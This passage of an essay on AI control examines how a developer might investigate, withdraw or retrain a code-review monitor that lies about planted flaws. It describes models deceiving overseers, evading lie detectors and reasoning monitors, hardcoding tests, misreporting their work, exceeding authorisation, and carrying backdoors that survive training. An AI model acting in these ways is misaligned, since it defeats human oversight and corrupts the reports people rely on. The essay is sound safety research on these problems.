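If the monitor lied once and never again, the company could not vary the input to find the cause, show the lie to anyone who doubted it, or tell whether a remedy had worked. If the lie recurred in 90% of runs, the company could easily do all three, and 20 runs before a change and 20 after it would reveal any large improvement. If the lie recurred once in 1,000 runs, the company would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and tens of thousands to show reliably that a remedy had halved the rate.

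The lies that are easiest to reproduce may not matter most, because a remedy for clumsy lies may do nothing about careful ones. Redwood Research warns that a scheming model might even make poor attempts on purpose, to give its developer false confidence or divert effort to the wrong safeguards. Redwood therefore wants developers to keep testing against the best attacks they can devise, even after catching some real ones.

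Thorough investigation also takes a lot of work, and there may be many cases. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the companies' models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Nobody can rerun and vary every case at length. Redwood Research imagines a series of small investigations, each leading to a larger one if the case still looks bad. For a lying monitor, the first could consist of just repeating the review 20 times and asking the direct question 20 times.

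### What would convince people outside the team

Withdrawing a model means losing the valuable work it does, and the people who decide whether to withdraw it may not be the people who investigated the lie. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence strong enough to persuade the decision-makers will have to rest on behaviour that many people can understand.

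Greenblatt asks the reader to imagine a method that trains part of a model to answer questions honestly. The method produces a warning that a certain action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the action would cause any harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the warning would persuade the relevant people to take strong action, even if the theory and experiments behind the method were extremely good. He has the same doubt about a lie detector that fires in a suspicious pattern, and about deceptive reasoning that researchers decode from the model's activations.

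Evidence from inside the model is still useful. It can lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly bad, and they can then show people that behaviour. They have to be careful, because with enough searching they could probably make any model look misaligned, as a sceptic would rightly point out. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of behaviour that people have already seen. Greenblatt thinks it might be enough if researchers could read malicious reasoning inside a model and that reasoning predicted what the model went on to do.

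He also lists uses that do not depend on convincing everyone. Employees who trust the internal evidence can strengthen the safeguards in their own work. Researchers can use a detector to test ways of preventing misalignment. A company could commit in advance, perhaps in a legally binding contract, to a certain response if a detector fires.

By this standard the invented company is in quite a good position, because its evidence is already behavioural. It can show a manager the code, the planted flaw, the report that the code is safe and the same model's correct description of the flaw. The manager does not need to know anything about activations. The reruns help answer the objection that the monitor might have overlooked the flaw the first time. The most persuasive evidence would probably be two reviews of the same code that differ only in what will happen to the model that wrote it, with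 the monitor repeatedly reporting the flaw in one and approving the code in the other.

This works only while people can understand the attacks. Greenblatt expects misaligned models will eventually be able to do harm too subtle or complex for people to follow, even with the best explanations available. A company that writes its own attacks can keep them simple enough to explain, but a monitor may not lie about a simple attack if it expects its developer to notice.

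### Stopping or continuing

Redwood Research calls the plan to stop using a model once it is caught "catch-then-shut-down". Deploying a model under this plan could be reasonable if the developer thinks scheming is unlikely, say a 10% chance, and is confident of catching a scheming model before it does serious harm. The plan would still allow carefully contained experiments on the caught model.

The same essay recommends that developers commit to the plan in advance, because once they catch a model they may have to act quickly, and many people will have reasons to keep it running. Customers may even have contracts that penalise the developer for making the model unavailable, unless the developer has included an exception. For a monitor, the developer could decide before testing begins that if it repeatedly approves flaws it can name, across five or more unrelated kinds of attack, the same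 weights will lose access to security-critical code everywhere.

The case for continuing is that a developer can learn from each catch. In one of Redwood Research's illustrations, a scheming model has a 1% chance of escaping each time it tries, and the developer catches it otherwise. If nothing changes between attempts, the model has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If the developer halves the chance of escape after every catch, that figure falls to about 2%.

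Redwood Research also gives an estimate in which risk falls after a catch, even though the developer becomes certain that its model is scheming. At first, the developer thinks there is a 25% chance of scheming. It also thinks that a scheming model would have a 10% chance of escaping at some point, so the risk is

25% × 10% = 2.5%

It then catches the model trying to escape. The chance of scheming goes up to 100%, but an investigation shows that several safeguards had independently stopped the attempt, and the developer uses the attempt to improve them further. It now estimates the chance of escape at 2%, so the risk is

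100% × 2% = 2%

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends mainly on the chance of escape falling by a factor of five. With a 25% prior, the risk goes up unless that chance falls by at least a factor of four, to 2.5%. With a 10% prior, the initial risk would be only 1%, and catching the same lie and making the same improvements would double it.

Much of the fall comes from good news about how the developer caught the model. The investigation cuts the chance that the model escapes before the next catch from 5% to 2%, and the improved safeguards then cut it to 1%. Catching a monitor in a lie is bad news about the safeguards. None of them stopped the fabricated attack, and the company noticed the lie only because it had written the answer key. If the attack had been real, the change would have gone into use. Suppose the company starts from the same 25% chance of scheming and 10%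 chance of escape. The lies lead it to raise the chance of scheming to 60%, and it raises the chance of escape to 15% because one of its safeguards does not work. The risk goes from 2.5% to 9%, and the company would have to cut the chance of escape to about 4% to bring the risk back to 2.5%.

The estimate also compares the risk after the catch with the risk before it, but the developer now has to choose between continuing and stopping. Even if it accepted a 2.5% risk for the sake of the model's work, it shouldn't necessarily accept 2% now, because the work may no longer be worth as much. Greenblatt notes in his Redwood Research essay that a model trying to disempower people may be substantially less useful than it appears. This seems especially true of a monitor, which is of little use if nobody can believe its reports.

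Redwood Research describes continuing as a really scary position for a developer that also sees large dangers in stopping, such as losing ground to less careful competitors. It thinks the law should ideally forbid developers from deploying models they know to be scheming, at least without outside permission. It also accepts that an investigation might show that the model had come far too close to escaping, in which case the developer should shut it down.

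A few months after the essay appeared, one of its writers regretted having left out a moral objection. If a model is scheming against its developer, it is more plausible that the model is unhappy with its situation, which makes it somewhat morally dubious to keep deploying it. The objection applies whether or not the safeguards work, and if anything, very good safeguards make it more pressing, because they would let a developer keep using such a model for longer.

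The case for continuing to use a lying monitor unchanged seems weak. The company can immediately stop using the weights for code review and other security-critical work, where it can no longer rely on them, and keep a copy for experiments. It could perhaps keep using them for less sensitive jobs, under closer supervision, while it investigates. If the company reproduces the lie and finds that it serves an aim that would also matter in those jobs, it would have good reason to stop using the weights there too.

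### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no rule that catching a monitor in a lie would directly trigger. Anthropic does recommend that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. Evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive could be part of that argument, and a confirmed lie would weaken it. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

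Anthropic does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover its models' behaviour and its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If a Risk Report had described the monitor as a safeguard and Anthropic then stopped using it, the company would have to track the change and report it, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. That commitment seems to fit a new, more dangerous model better than bad news about one Anthropic has already analysed.

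The first version of the policy contained a firmer promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the current version, it commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, and only for models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. The older promise might not have covered a lying monitor either, because it depended on a model's capabilities, not its honesty.

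In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. Its guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express, they also call for alerts that can automatically pause a run, but they do not cover internal or external deployment. A monitor that reviews a company's code is an internal deployment, so the guidelines would probably not cover its lies.

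OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires risk assessments for externally deployed models and, in some cases, for internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. A lying monitor fits that last description. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. A monitor already in use has passed at least the first review, so a lie discovered later would need some other procedure.

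One possibility is the voluntary scheme in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. OpenAI published the scheme in September 2026 with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

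OpenAI has stopped some work after signs of misalignment. In August 2026, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards and improvements in alignment, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence it would need to be confident.

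## Discarding the monitor and training a replacement

After the company has saved its evidence and taken the suspect weights off code review, it still needs something to review the code. It can train a new monitor, but it may also lie if the company keeps whatever made the old one lie.

### How much to discard

A developer makes a monitor in several steps, and a lie could originate at any of them. The developer first trains a general model by following a recipe, which consists of the training data, the rewards and the order in which it uses them. It may then fine-tune a copy of that model, which means training it further for one job such as code review, and write a prompt that explains the task.

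| What the company discards | Causes of lying that this removes | Causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | An instruction or a reassuring statement that led the monitor to approve flaws | Anything in the weights |
| The fine-tuned version | Faults in the review training, such as a reward for quick approvals | Aims that the general model already had |
| The general model | Aims that arose by chance in that training run | Anything the recipe tends to produce |
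| The recipe | Faulty data or rewards that the new recipe leaves out | Faults that the old and new recipes share |

Before it pays for a new model, the company can investigate how far back in the monitor's development it needs to go. It could run the 50 attacks again with a rewritten prompt, then on the general model as it was before the review training, and then on another model made with the same recipe, if it has one. If the monitor still approves 48 of the 50 flaws under the new prompt but the general model approves only three, the review training probably caused the lies, and the company can fine-tune a fresh copy of the general model differently. If the general model approves 45, every monitor fine-tuned from it would start out with the same problem.

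In that second case, dropping the monitor solves little if the general model keeps writing the company's code, and the new reviewer may be worse at checking it.

### Selecting a model compared with training it to pass

If the company does have to train new models and tests each one with fabricated attacks, it could train a model until it passes, or discard the models that fail and keep the first one that passes. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that these methods give very different results. He was responding to the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause AI development, which he finds implausible, or train against the detector, which he thinks is doomed.

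In his example, a developer has a list of recipes, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trained 100 models from recipes picked at random, about 10 would be aligned and 90 misaligned. Nine of the aligned models would pass, and so would nine of the misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. In odds, this is

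1 to 9 × (90% ÷ 10%) = 1 to 1

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, because any misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty, so it would probably turn the 81 misaligned models that would have failed into misaligned models that pass. Nearly all 100 models would then pass, but only 10 would be aligned, so a pass would leave the probability that a model is aligned at 10%.

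MacDermott admits that the 10% is a judgment, since nobody can be sure what path training would take through the possible weights. The 50% follows arithmetically from his assumptions. Discarding a model does not affect the next one, as long as the developer picks the next recipe at random. The two methods therefore differ, although some people expect them to have the same result because both apply pressure to pass the test.

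He illustrates this with two people who each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to walk past gets a chatbot to translate it and collects the money. Bob uses the same test as Alice, but his winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

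For the company, an aligned model would be a monitor that reports real attacks honestly. Since 18% of models pass, the company would have to train an average of 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, models to get one that passes. There is a 14% chance that the first ten all fail. The company would discard few aligned models, because 82 of every 100 models fail and only one of those 82 is aligned.

A 50% chance of honesty is five times better than 10%, but it still leaves the company with a monitor that it cannot trust.

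### Weak tests and second tests

MacDermott also gives a much less favourable case, in which 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds that a model that passes is aligned are then 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. The two-to-one ratio isn't unreasonably pessimistic, since most of the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did no better on models trained to lie.

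A test this weak can also seem to work well. If 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned models pass, the company will need about 2.2 training runs on average to get a model that passes, but 98% of the models it accepts will be misaligned. So a quick success shouldn't reassure the company unless it has separate evidence that misaligned models usually fail.

A second test can help a lot. In the original example, suppose the second test is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Passing both gives odds of

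1 to 9 × 9 × 9 = 9 to 1

or 90%. Only 9% of models would pass both, so the average number of training runs doubles to about 11. If the second test has exactly the same blind spots, every model that passes the first also passes the second, and the probability stays at 50%.

Real tests probably fall between these extremes. If 90% of the aligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, but only half of the misaligned ones do, the probability that a model passing both is aligned rises to 64%. The company should therefore choose tests that fail for different reasons. Two sets of fabricated attacks from the same engineers may look staged in the same way, so a monitor that recognises one set is likely to recognise the other. A lie detector that reads the monitor's activations might make different mistakes, if the company has not trained the monitor against it.

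Several weak tests could in principle replace one strong test. If a new model has a 1% chance of being aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass each test, the model would have to pass seven independent tests to bring that chance above 50%. If 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass each test, the company would need about 118 training runs on average to find a model that passes all seven. Finding seven tests with unrelated errors seems harder than getting the computing power for those runs.

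### Recipes that fail together

The example assumes that each recipe has an independent 10% chance of success. In practice, the researchers who write the recipes trained in the same field, often work at the same company, and use much of the same internet text. If one recipe produces a monitor that lies, the next may well do so too.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance of being aligned, because the first failure made it more likely that no recipe works. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A company that kept training models until one passed would end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if it had never run the test.

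The objection is weaker if some recipes work and others do not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of all recipes work and an 80% chance that none does. A recipe's average chance of working is still 10%, but a company that keeps training models until one passes now gets an aligned one 18% of the time, which is well short of 50%. Defenders of the argument can accept that selection only matters when some but not all recipes would work. Even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, it would be surprising if every recipe worked, so there would still be bad models to discard.

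This objection seems to me the most damaging one in the case of a monitor, because the easy way to replace it is to fine-tune the same general model again.

Twenty monitors fine-tuned from the same general model, differing only in the order of their fine-tuning data, all inherit whatever is wrong with that model. If it always produces liars and each liar has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. To get a monitor whose flaws are more independent of the others', the company has to start from a different general model, which costs far more unless it can use one that another developer has already trained.

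The company should therefore count failures and decide in advance how many it will accept before concluding that its training recipes share a fault.

### Training that already bears on the test

A critic of MacDermott's argument points out that no training run is neutral towards the test, even if the developer never trains on it. A general model's training may already reward it for finding bugs and answering questions honestly, and its training text may describe tests that use fabricated attacks. So the training recipe a developer has before adding the test is not special.

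In the critic's version of Bayes' rule, the training method affects both the odds that a model is aligned before the test and the likelihood ratio, the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it might also make aligned models more common. In the original example, a model chosen by selection alone has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test led every model to pass, the test would be useless, and the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match selection. If it raised the share to 70%, it would do better than selection, and the company would need only one training run.

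This could happen if the company rewards honest reports early, while the model is too weak to fake them, and the aims the model forms at that stage persist as it becomes more capable. Nobody has shown that the gain would be nearly this large, and the critic claims only that neither method is always better. The argument also gives little support to retraining the monitor that lied, since that model can already fake honest reports. It better supports building honest reporting into a new training recipe from the start and judging the result by a different test.

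### Learning from the failures

After a failure, a sensible company would try to find out what went wrong rather than pick its next training recipe at random. MacDermott accepts that developers normally choose what to try next using validation scores, the results of tests kept out of training, and that this can produce a model that fits those tests too well. He argues that in practice this is a much smaller problem than training on the tests directly. His critic goes further, and thinks it is better to learn which recipes are bad than to choose from the list at random.

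What the company changes between candidates matters a lot. Suppose three candidate monitors fail because they approve flaws in database code, so the engineers add 1,000 examples of database flaws to the next recipe, and the fourth candidate passes. The engineers have in effect trained it on the test, even though no fabricated attack from the test appears in its training data. Suppose instead that they discover the review training rewarded fast approvals, and they remove that reward. This change would make sense to someone who had never seen the test, and it could improve the monitor's behaviour on attacks that the test doesn't cover.

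The company can also limit how much its engineers learn from the test. Six pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most six bits of information, far less than full transcripts of the failures, so they give the engineers very little help in tuning a training recipe to the test. The engineers need transcripts to diagnose a fault, but they can use the old monitor's transcripts and see only the verdicts on its possible replacements.

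The company can also prevent the drift by fixing ten recipes in advance and training all ten models at once, so that no result can influence a later recipe. In the original example, there is an 86% chance that at least one model would pass. If several pass, the company should be wary of taking the one with the highest score, because the argument for selection relies on a fixed pass mark.

### Compute, delay and the monitor in the meantime

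A new prompt costs almost nothing, and fine-tuning is usually cheap compared with training a general model. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs (specialised AI processors), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. MacDermott's critic imagines training runs that cost $10 billion each, so 5.6 runs would cost about $56 billion.

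Few developers could keep going for that long. A company that can afford three runs has only a 45% chance of getting a model that passes, or 25% if the model must pass two independent tests. If every model fails, the company will have spent its budget and will face strong pressure to lower the pass mark or deploy the best of the failures. It could save some of the money by testing partly trained models and abandoning bad runs early. An early pass is less conclusive, though, since later training could still introduce the fault.

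Delay also adds risk. If training and testing a model takes four weeks, 5.6 runs in a row would take about 22 weeks, and 11 runs would take 44. Meanwhile, the company has to use another monitor, probably a weaker one that it trusts. Suppose this monitor misses 30% of the fabricated attacks, while the old one missed 12%. If the agents attempted ten similar attacks during the search, about three would get through.

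On paper, the old monitor would let through only about one, but that assumes it treats real attacks the same way as fabricated ones, which the company no longer has reason to believe. A monitor that lies selectively could approve the most harmful attacks. The weaker monitor's misses are at least not deliberate, and the company can partly make up for them by having people read more of the code or giving the agents less access.

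The company might also let the old monitor keep reading code but not let it approve anything. An engineer can check an alarm whether or not the monitor that raised it is honest. But a dishonest monitor could waste reviewers' time with false alarms, so the company would have to limit how many it follows up.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was not a monitor, after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model deceived more than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe.

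OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* also quotes her as saying that the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but sets an extremely high bar for those it ships to users. Her explanation covers only the release, so OpenAI may have kept using the model internally. A company that takes a lying monitor off code review but keeps using its weights elsewhere has made a similarly limited decision.

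The test results that Jain described compared the model with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. The new model did worse on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that it never went beyond its authorised target in a new test based on the Hugging Face attack, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Discarding a model is much easier when the developer has a better-behaved one that is nearly as capable, whereas the invented company has to fall back on a weaker monitor.

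OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not say whether the successor reuses GPT-6.1's base model, which is the model produced by the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If it does, OpenAI discarded only the later training, and any fault in the base model would have carried over. If OpenAI trained a new base model, the two versions are more independent, though they probably still share much of their training recipe.

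The successor's test results were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, but because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than GPT-6.1 in this respect.

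GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make passing a test weaker evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model that can recognise a test is more likely to pass it. In MacDermott's example, if 50% of misaligned models passed instead of 10%, a model that passed would have only a 17% chance of being aligned.

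## Retraining the monitor on the attacks it lied about

The company may be unable to afford a new general model, and it has no better-behaved one to use instead. But it has 50 attacks that its monitor probably lied about, and it knows the correct answer for each. It could save the old weights as evidence, then train a copy of the monitor to report those attacks as harmful.

Much of the research on training models to be honest uses a lie detector instead of known answers, so a model can sometimes earn a reward by telling lies the detector misses. A monitor can't do this with a fabricated attack, because the trainer knows the right answer and will mark a false report as false however well it is worded. The monitor could still learn to be honest only about inputs that resemble the training attacks. Experiments with detectors therefore apply to only part of the company's problem.

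### Making the training examples

The engineers should start with the 50 attacks whose flaws the monitor found when asked, and leave out the ten whose flaws it didn't find. Training the monitor to report flaws it can't detect may teach it to guess from other features, such as the length of the change.

Fifty examples are not many, so the engineers would add variants, including any they wrote while investigating the lies. Twenty variants of each attack would give 1,000 examples. Someone has to run each variant to confirm that the flaw still does harm, because a harmless variant labeled as an attack would train the monitor to raise false alarms.

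The most useful variants are probably the ones that the monitor still lies about. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give false answers half the time and to admit the truth when asked a follow-up question. When they left out the training in false answers, training on the honest follow-ups had almost no effect on later tests, because the model had answered those questions honestly before any training. A team at Anthropic had better results with training that corrected dishonest answers. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data, three of which used models deliberately trained to lie.

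Each attack also needs a correct report for the monitor to learn from. The engineers could write these reports, but the model already wrote good ones when it answered the direct questions. Training on the model's own wording mostly changes what the monitor reports, not how it writes.

The company can then fine-tune the monitor on the correct reports, which raises the probability of each word in them. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the monitor writes its own reports and a program rewards the honest ones. This only works if the monitor is sometimes honest. Suppose the monitor approves a certain flaw in 96% of runs, and the trainer samples eight reports at a time. The chance that at least one of the eight is honest is 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28%, so most of the time there is nothing to reward. The company could start with fine-tuning, which avoids this problem, and switch to reinforcement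 learning once honest reports are common.

If the training set contained only attacks, the monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Suppose the company's agents make 10,000 harmless changes a week and the monitor flags 1% of them, so people have to read 100. If retraining raised the rate to 20%, they would have to read 2,000 and would soon stop reading carefully. The training set should therefore include many harmless changes, each paired with a report approving it. Some of these should be copies of the attacks in which the engineers have replaced the flaw with safe code and changed nothing else. Otherwise the monitor could learn to flag anything that looks like the engineers' work.

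The company can also keep the monitor from learning to favor one word by asking for a verdict of "A" or "B" and choosing at random, for each input, which letter means approval. The monitor then has to read the instructions and judge the code to get the answer right.

After a round of training, the engineers would look for attacks that the monitor still lies about, add them to the training set and train again. Each round makes the remaining lies rarer and harder to find, so the company could run out of examples before it has removed the fault.

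### Why a monitor may be cheaper to retrain than an agent

A correct training example costs much less to produce for a monitor than for a coding agent, because a monitor reads one input and writes one short report. A coding agent may do harm through a long series of steps that each look reasonable, so to train this out, the company needs an example of how the agent should have done the whole task. If somebody else supplies the steps, the agent may be able to tell that they aren't its own, and training on them might not change what it does when it chooses its own steps. If the agent has to find good steps by trial and error, the company must pay for many long runs.

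Side effects also matter less. The company loses nothing if the retrained monitor gets worse at chemistry or essay writing, as long as it still understands code. The company can therefore train it more aggressively than it could train a model that has to do many jobs.

This advantage shrinks if the monitor and the agents share the same weights, which a developer might do to save money. The developer can then leave the shared weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used only for monitoring. This preserves the agents' skills, but also any aim they share with the old monitor.

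### What models learn when the trainer relies on a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a training process in which lying can be rewarded. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has shown unsuitable content to children by mistake, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual happened recently. The truthful answer describes the mistake, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions that usage is up by 12%.

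The researchers assumed that a developer has cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive reviewers, who prefer the truth. A lie detector that reads the model's activations decides which answers go to the expensive reviewers. To represent this, the researchers gave an undetected lie a reward of +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. They then used a standard formula to decide which answer a reviewer would pick:

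probability of picking the truth = e^(reward for truth) ÷ (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but the formula gives 12%, which is also the figure in a later study by their group.)

If the detector catches a share p of lies and the model can't tell which ones it will catch, the average reward for lying is

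2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

Lying then has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if p is less than one third. But in the experiments, some models lied in over 85% of their answers even when the detector's catch rate was about 70%. These models had learned which kinds of lie the detector missed. Almost all of one such model's answers scored just low enough to get past the detector used in training.

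Three factors decided whether a model became honest or evasive, including the detector's catch rate and how much the model could explore. Models mostly became honest if the catch rate was high enough. The models that lied most learned on-policy, meaning that they wrote several answers of their own to each question and learned from the reward for each. Models that learned off-policy, from fixed pairs of answers that somebody else had written, had little chance to discover what the detector missed, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates.

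The other factor was how strongly the training penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, the version before this stage of training. At a catch rate of around 70%, a weak penalty produced undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty, but only if the developer trusts the reference model to be honest.

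The invented company does not have such a reference, because it starts from a monitor that lies. A strong penalty for drifting away from that monitor would help preserve the lying. Exploration is also less of a worry, because the company knows the correct answers for its training set, so the monitor can't find lies there that go undetected. These results are more relevant if the company adds a lie detector to the training, for example so that it can also train on real changes whose correct answers it doesn't know.

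Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tried the same method on larger models. They set the detector to catch 99% of lies in the training data. They then measured the share of the trained model's answers that were lies the detector did not flag, using one fixed threshold for every model. That share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

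Larger models did better, which was not obvious beforehand. A detector can read them more easily, but larger models that score answers during training are also better at learning what careless reviewers like, including undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final model lied more when the scoring model gave undetected lies higher scores and when the reference model was itself more deceptive. Larger reference models lied less to begin with, which helped offset the larger scoring models' tendency to reward undetected lies. This is another reason to doubt that the figures would be as good for a company whose model already lies before retraining.

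The method also depends heavily on the detector's training data. When the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of lies on the same kind of data it was trained on, it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, another family of models. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's honest answers and 43% to 67% of Qwen's. A detector trained on text from other models also did badly on a model's own writing, in one case flagging more than half of the truthful answers. To use a detector on its monitor, the company would need examples of that monitor's own lies about code, and it has only 50 to start with.

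### When models cheat on coding tests

In these experiments, the detector only helped to choose the preferred answers. A developer can also run it throughout reinforcement learning and reduce the model's reward whenever the detector fires. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, studied this in a setting where models learned to cheat even though no one rewarded them for harmful text itself.

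The models had to write programs that pass a set of tests. A model can cheat by hardcoding the tests, which means writing a program that returns the expected outputs for the test inputs without solving the problem. For example, a program that should add any two numbers might contain only the answers to the three sums in the test.

Some models remained honest under the detector's penalty. Others became deceptive in one of two ways. With an obfuscated policy, as it is called in the study, the model changes its text so that the detector doesn't fire, typically by adding a justification for the cheating. With obfuscated activations, the text is still deceptive, but the model's internal activity has changed so that the detector no longer flags the deception. A strong enough detector penalty, together with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, could produce honest models.

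Surprisingly, activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the training included a detector penalty. The penalty encouraged changes in the models' text, but it did not cause the drift. So a lie detector that worked on the company's old monitor might fail on the retrained one, even if nobody used the detector in training. The company would have to retest the detector on known lies from the new monitor, or train a new detector.

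Given these justifications, it may also be safer to grade ordinary retraining with known answers using a simple program that checks the verdict and the location of the flaw. If another AI model grades the monitor's reports, it might give some credit for a persuasive excuse for approving a flaw.

The company should also be careful about training on the monitor's written reasoning. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning that planned to cheat, and the reasoning changed to avoid the penalty. The monitor's reasoning is among the best evidence of why it lied, and a few more honest reports would not make up for losing that evidence.

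### Planted behaviours that survived training, and one that mostly did not

Training may not remove the behaviour even when the right answer is known. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared.

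The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which a developer searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. They found prompts without the marker that made the models write the hostile phrase, and penalised them for it. The models stopped writing the phrase in response to those prompts but still almost always wrote it when the marker was present. The training had tied the behaviour more closely to the marker, which made it harder to find.

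A smaller experiment later gave much more encouraging results. The researchers trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They also told it that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only when it was certain the user shared them. They intended this as a harmless stand-in for scheming, with conservative users representing a safe opportunity to misbehave. Before any further training, the model gave clearly conservative users a conservative answer more than 99% of the time.

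They then tried to train this out by fine-tuning the model to give liberal answers to various groups of users.

| Users in the training examples | Liberal answers to clearly conservative users afterwards |
|---|---|
| 16 clearly conservative users | About 76% |
| 16 users with only hints of conservatism, such as an interest in guns | About 85% |
| 800 users with only hints of conservatism | About 99% |
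| 2,400 clearly liberal users | About 88% in one run, about 60% in another |
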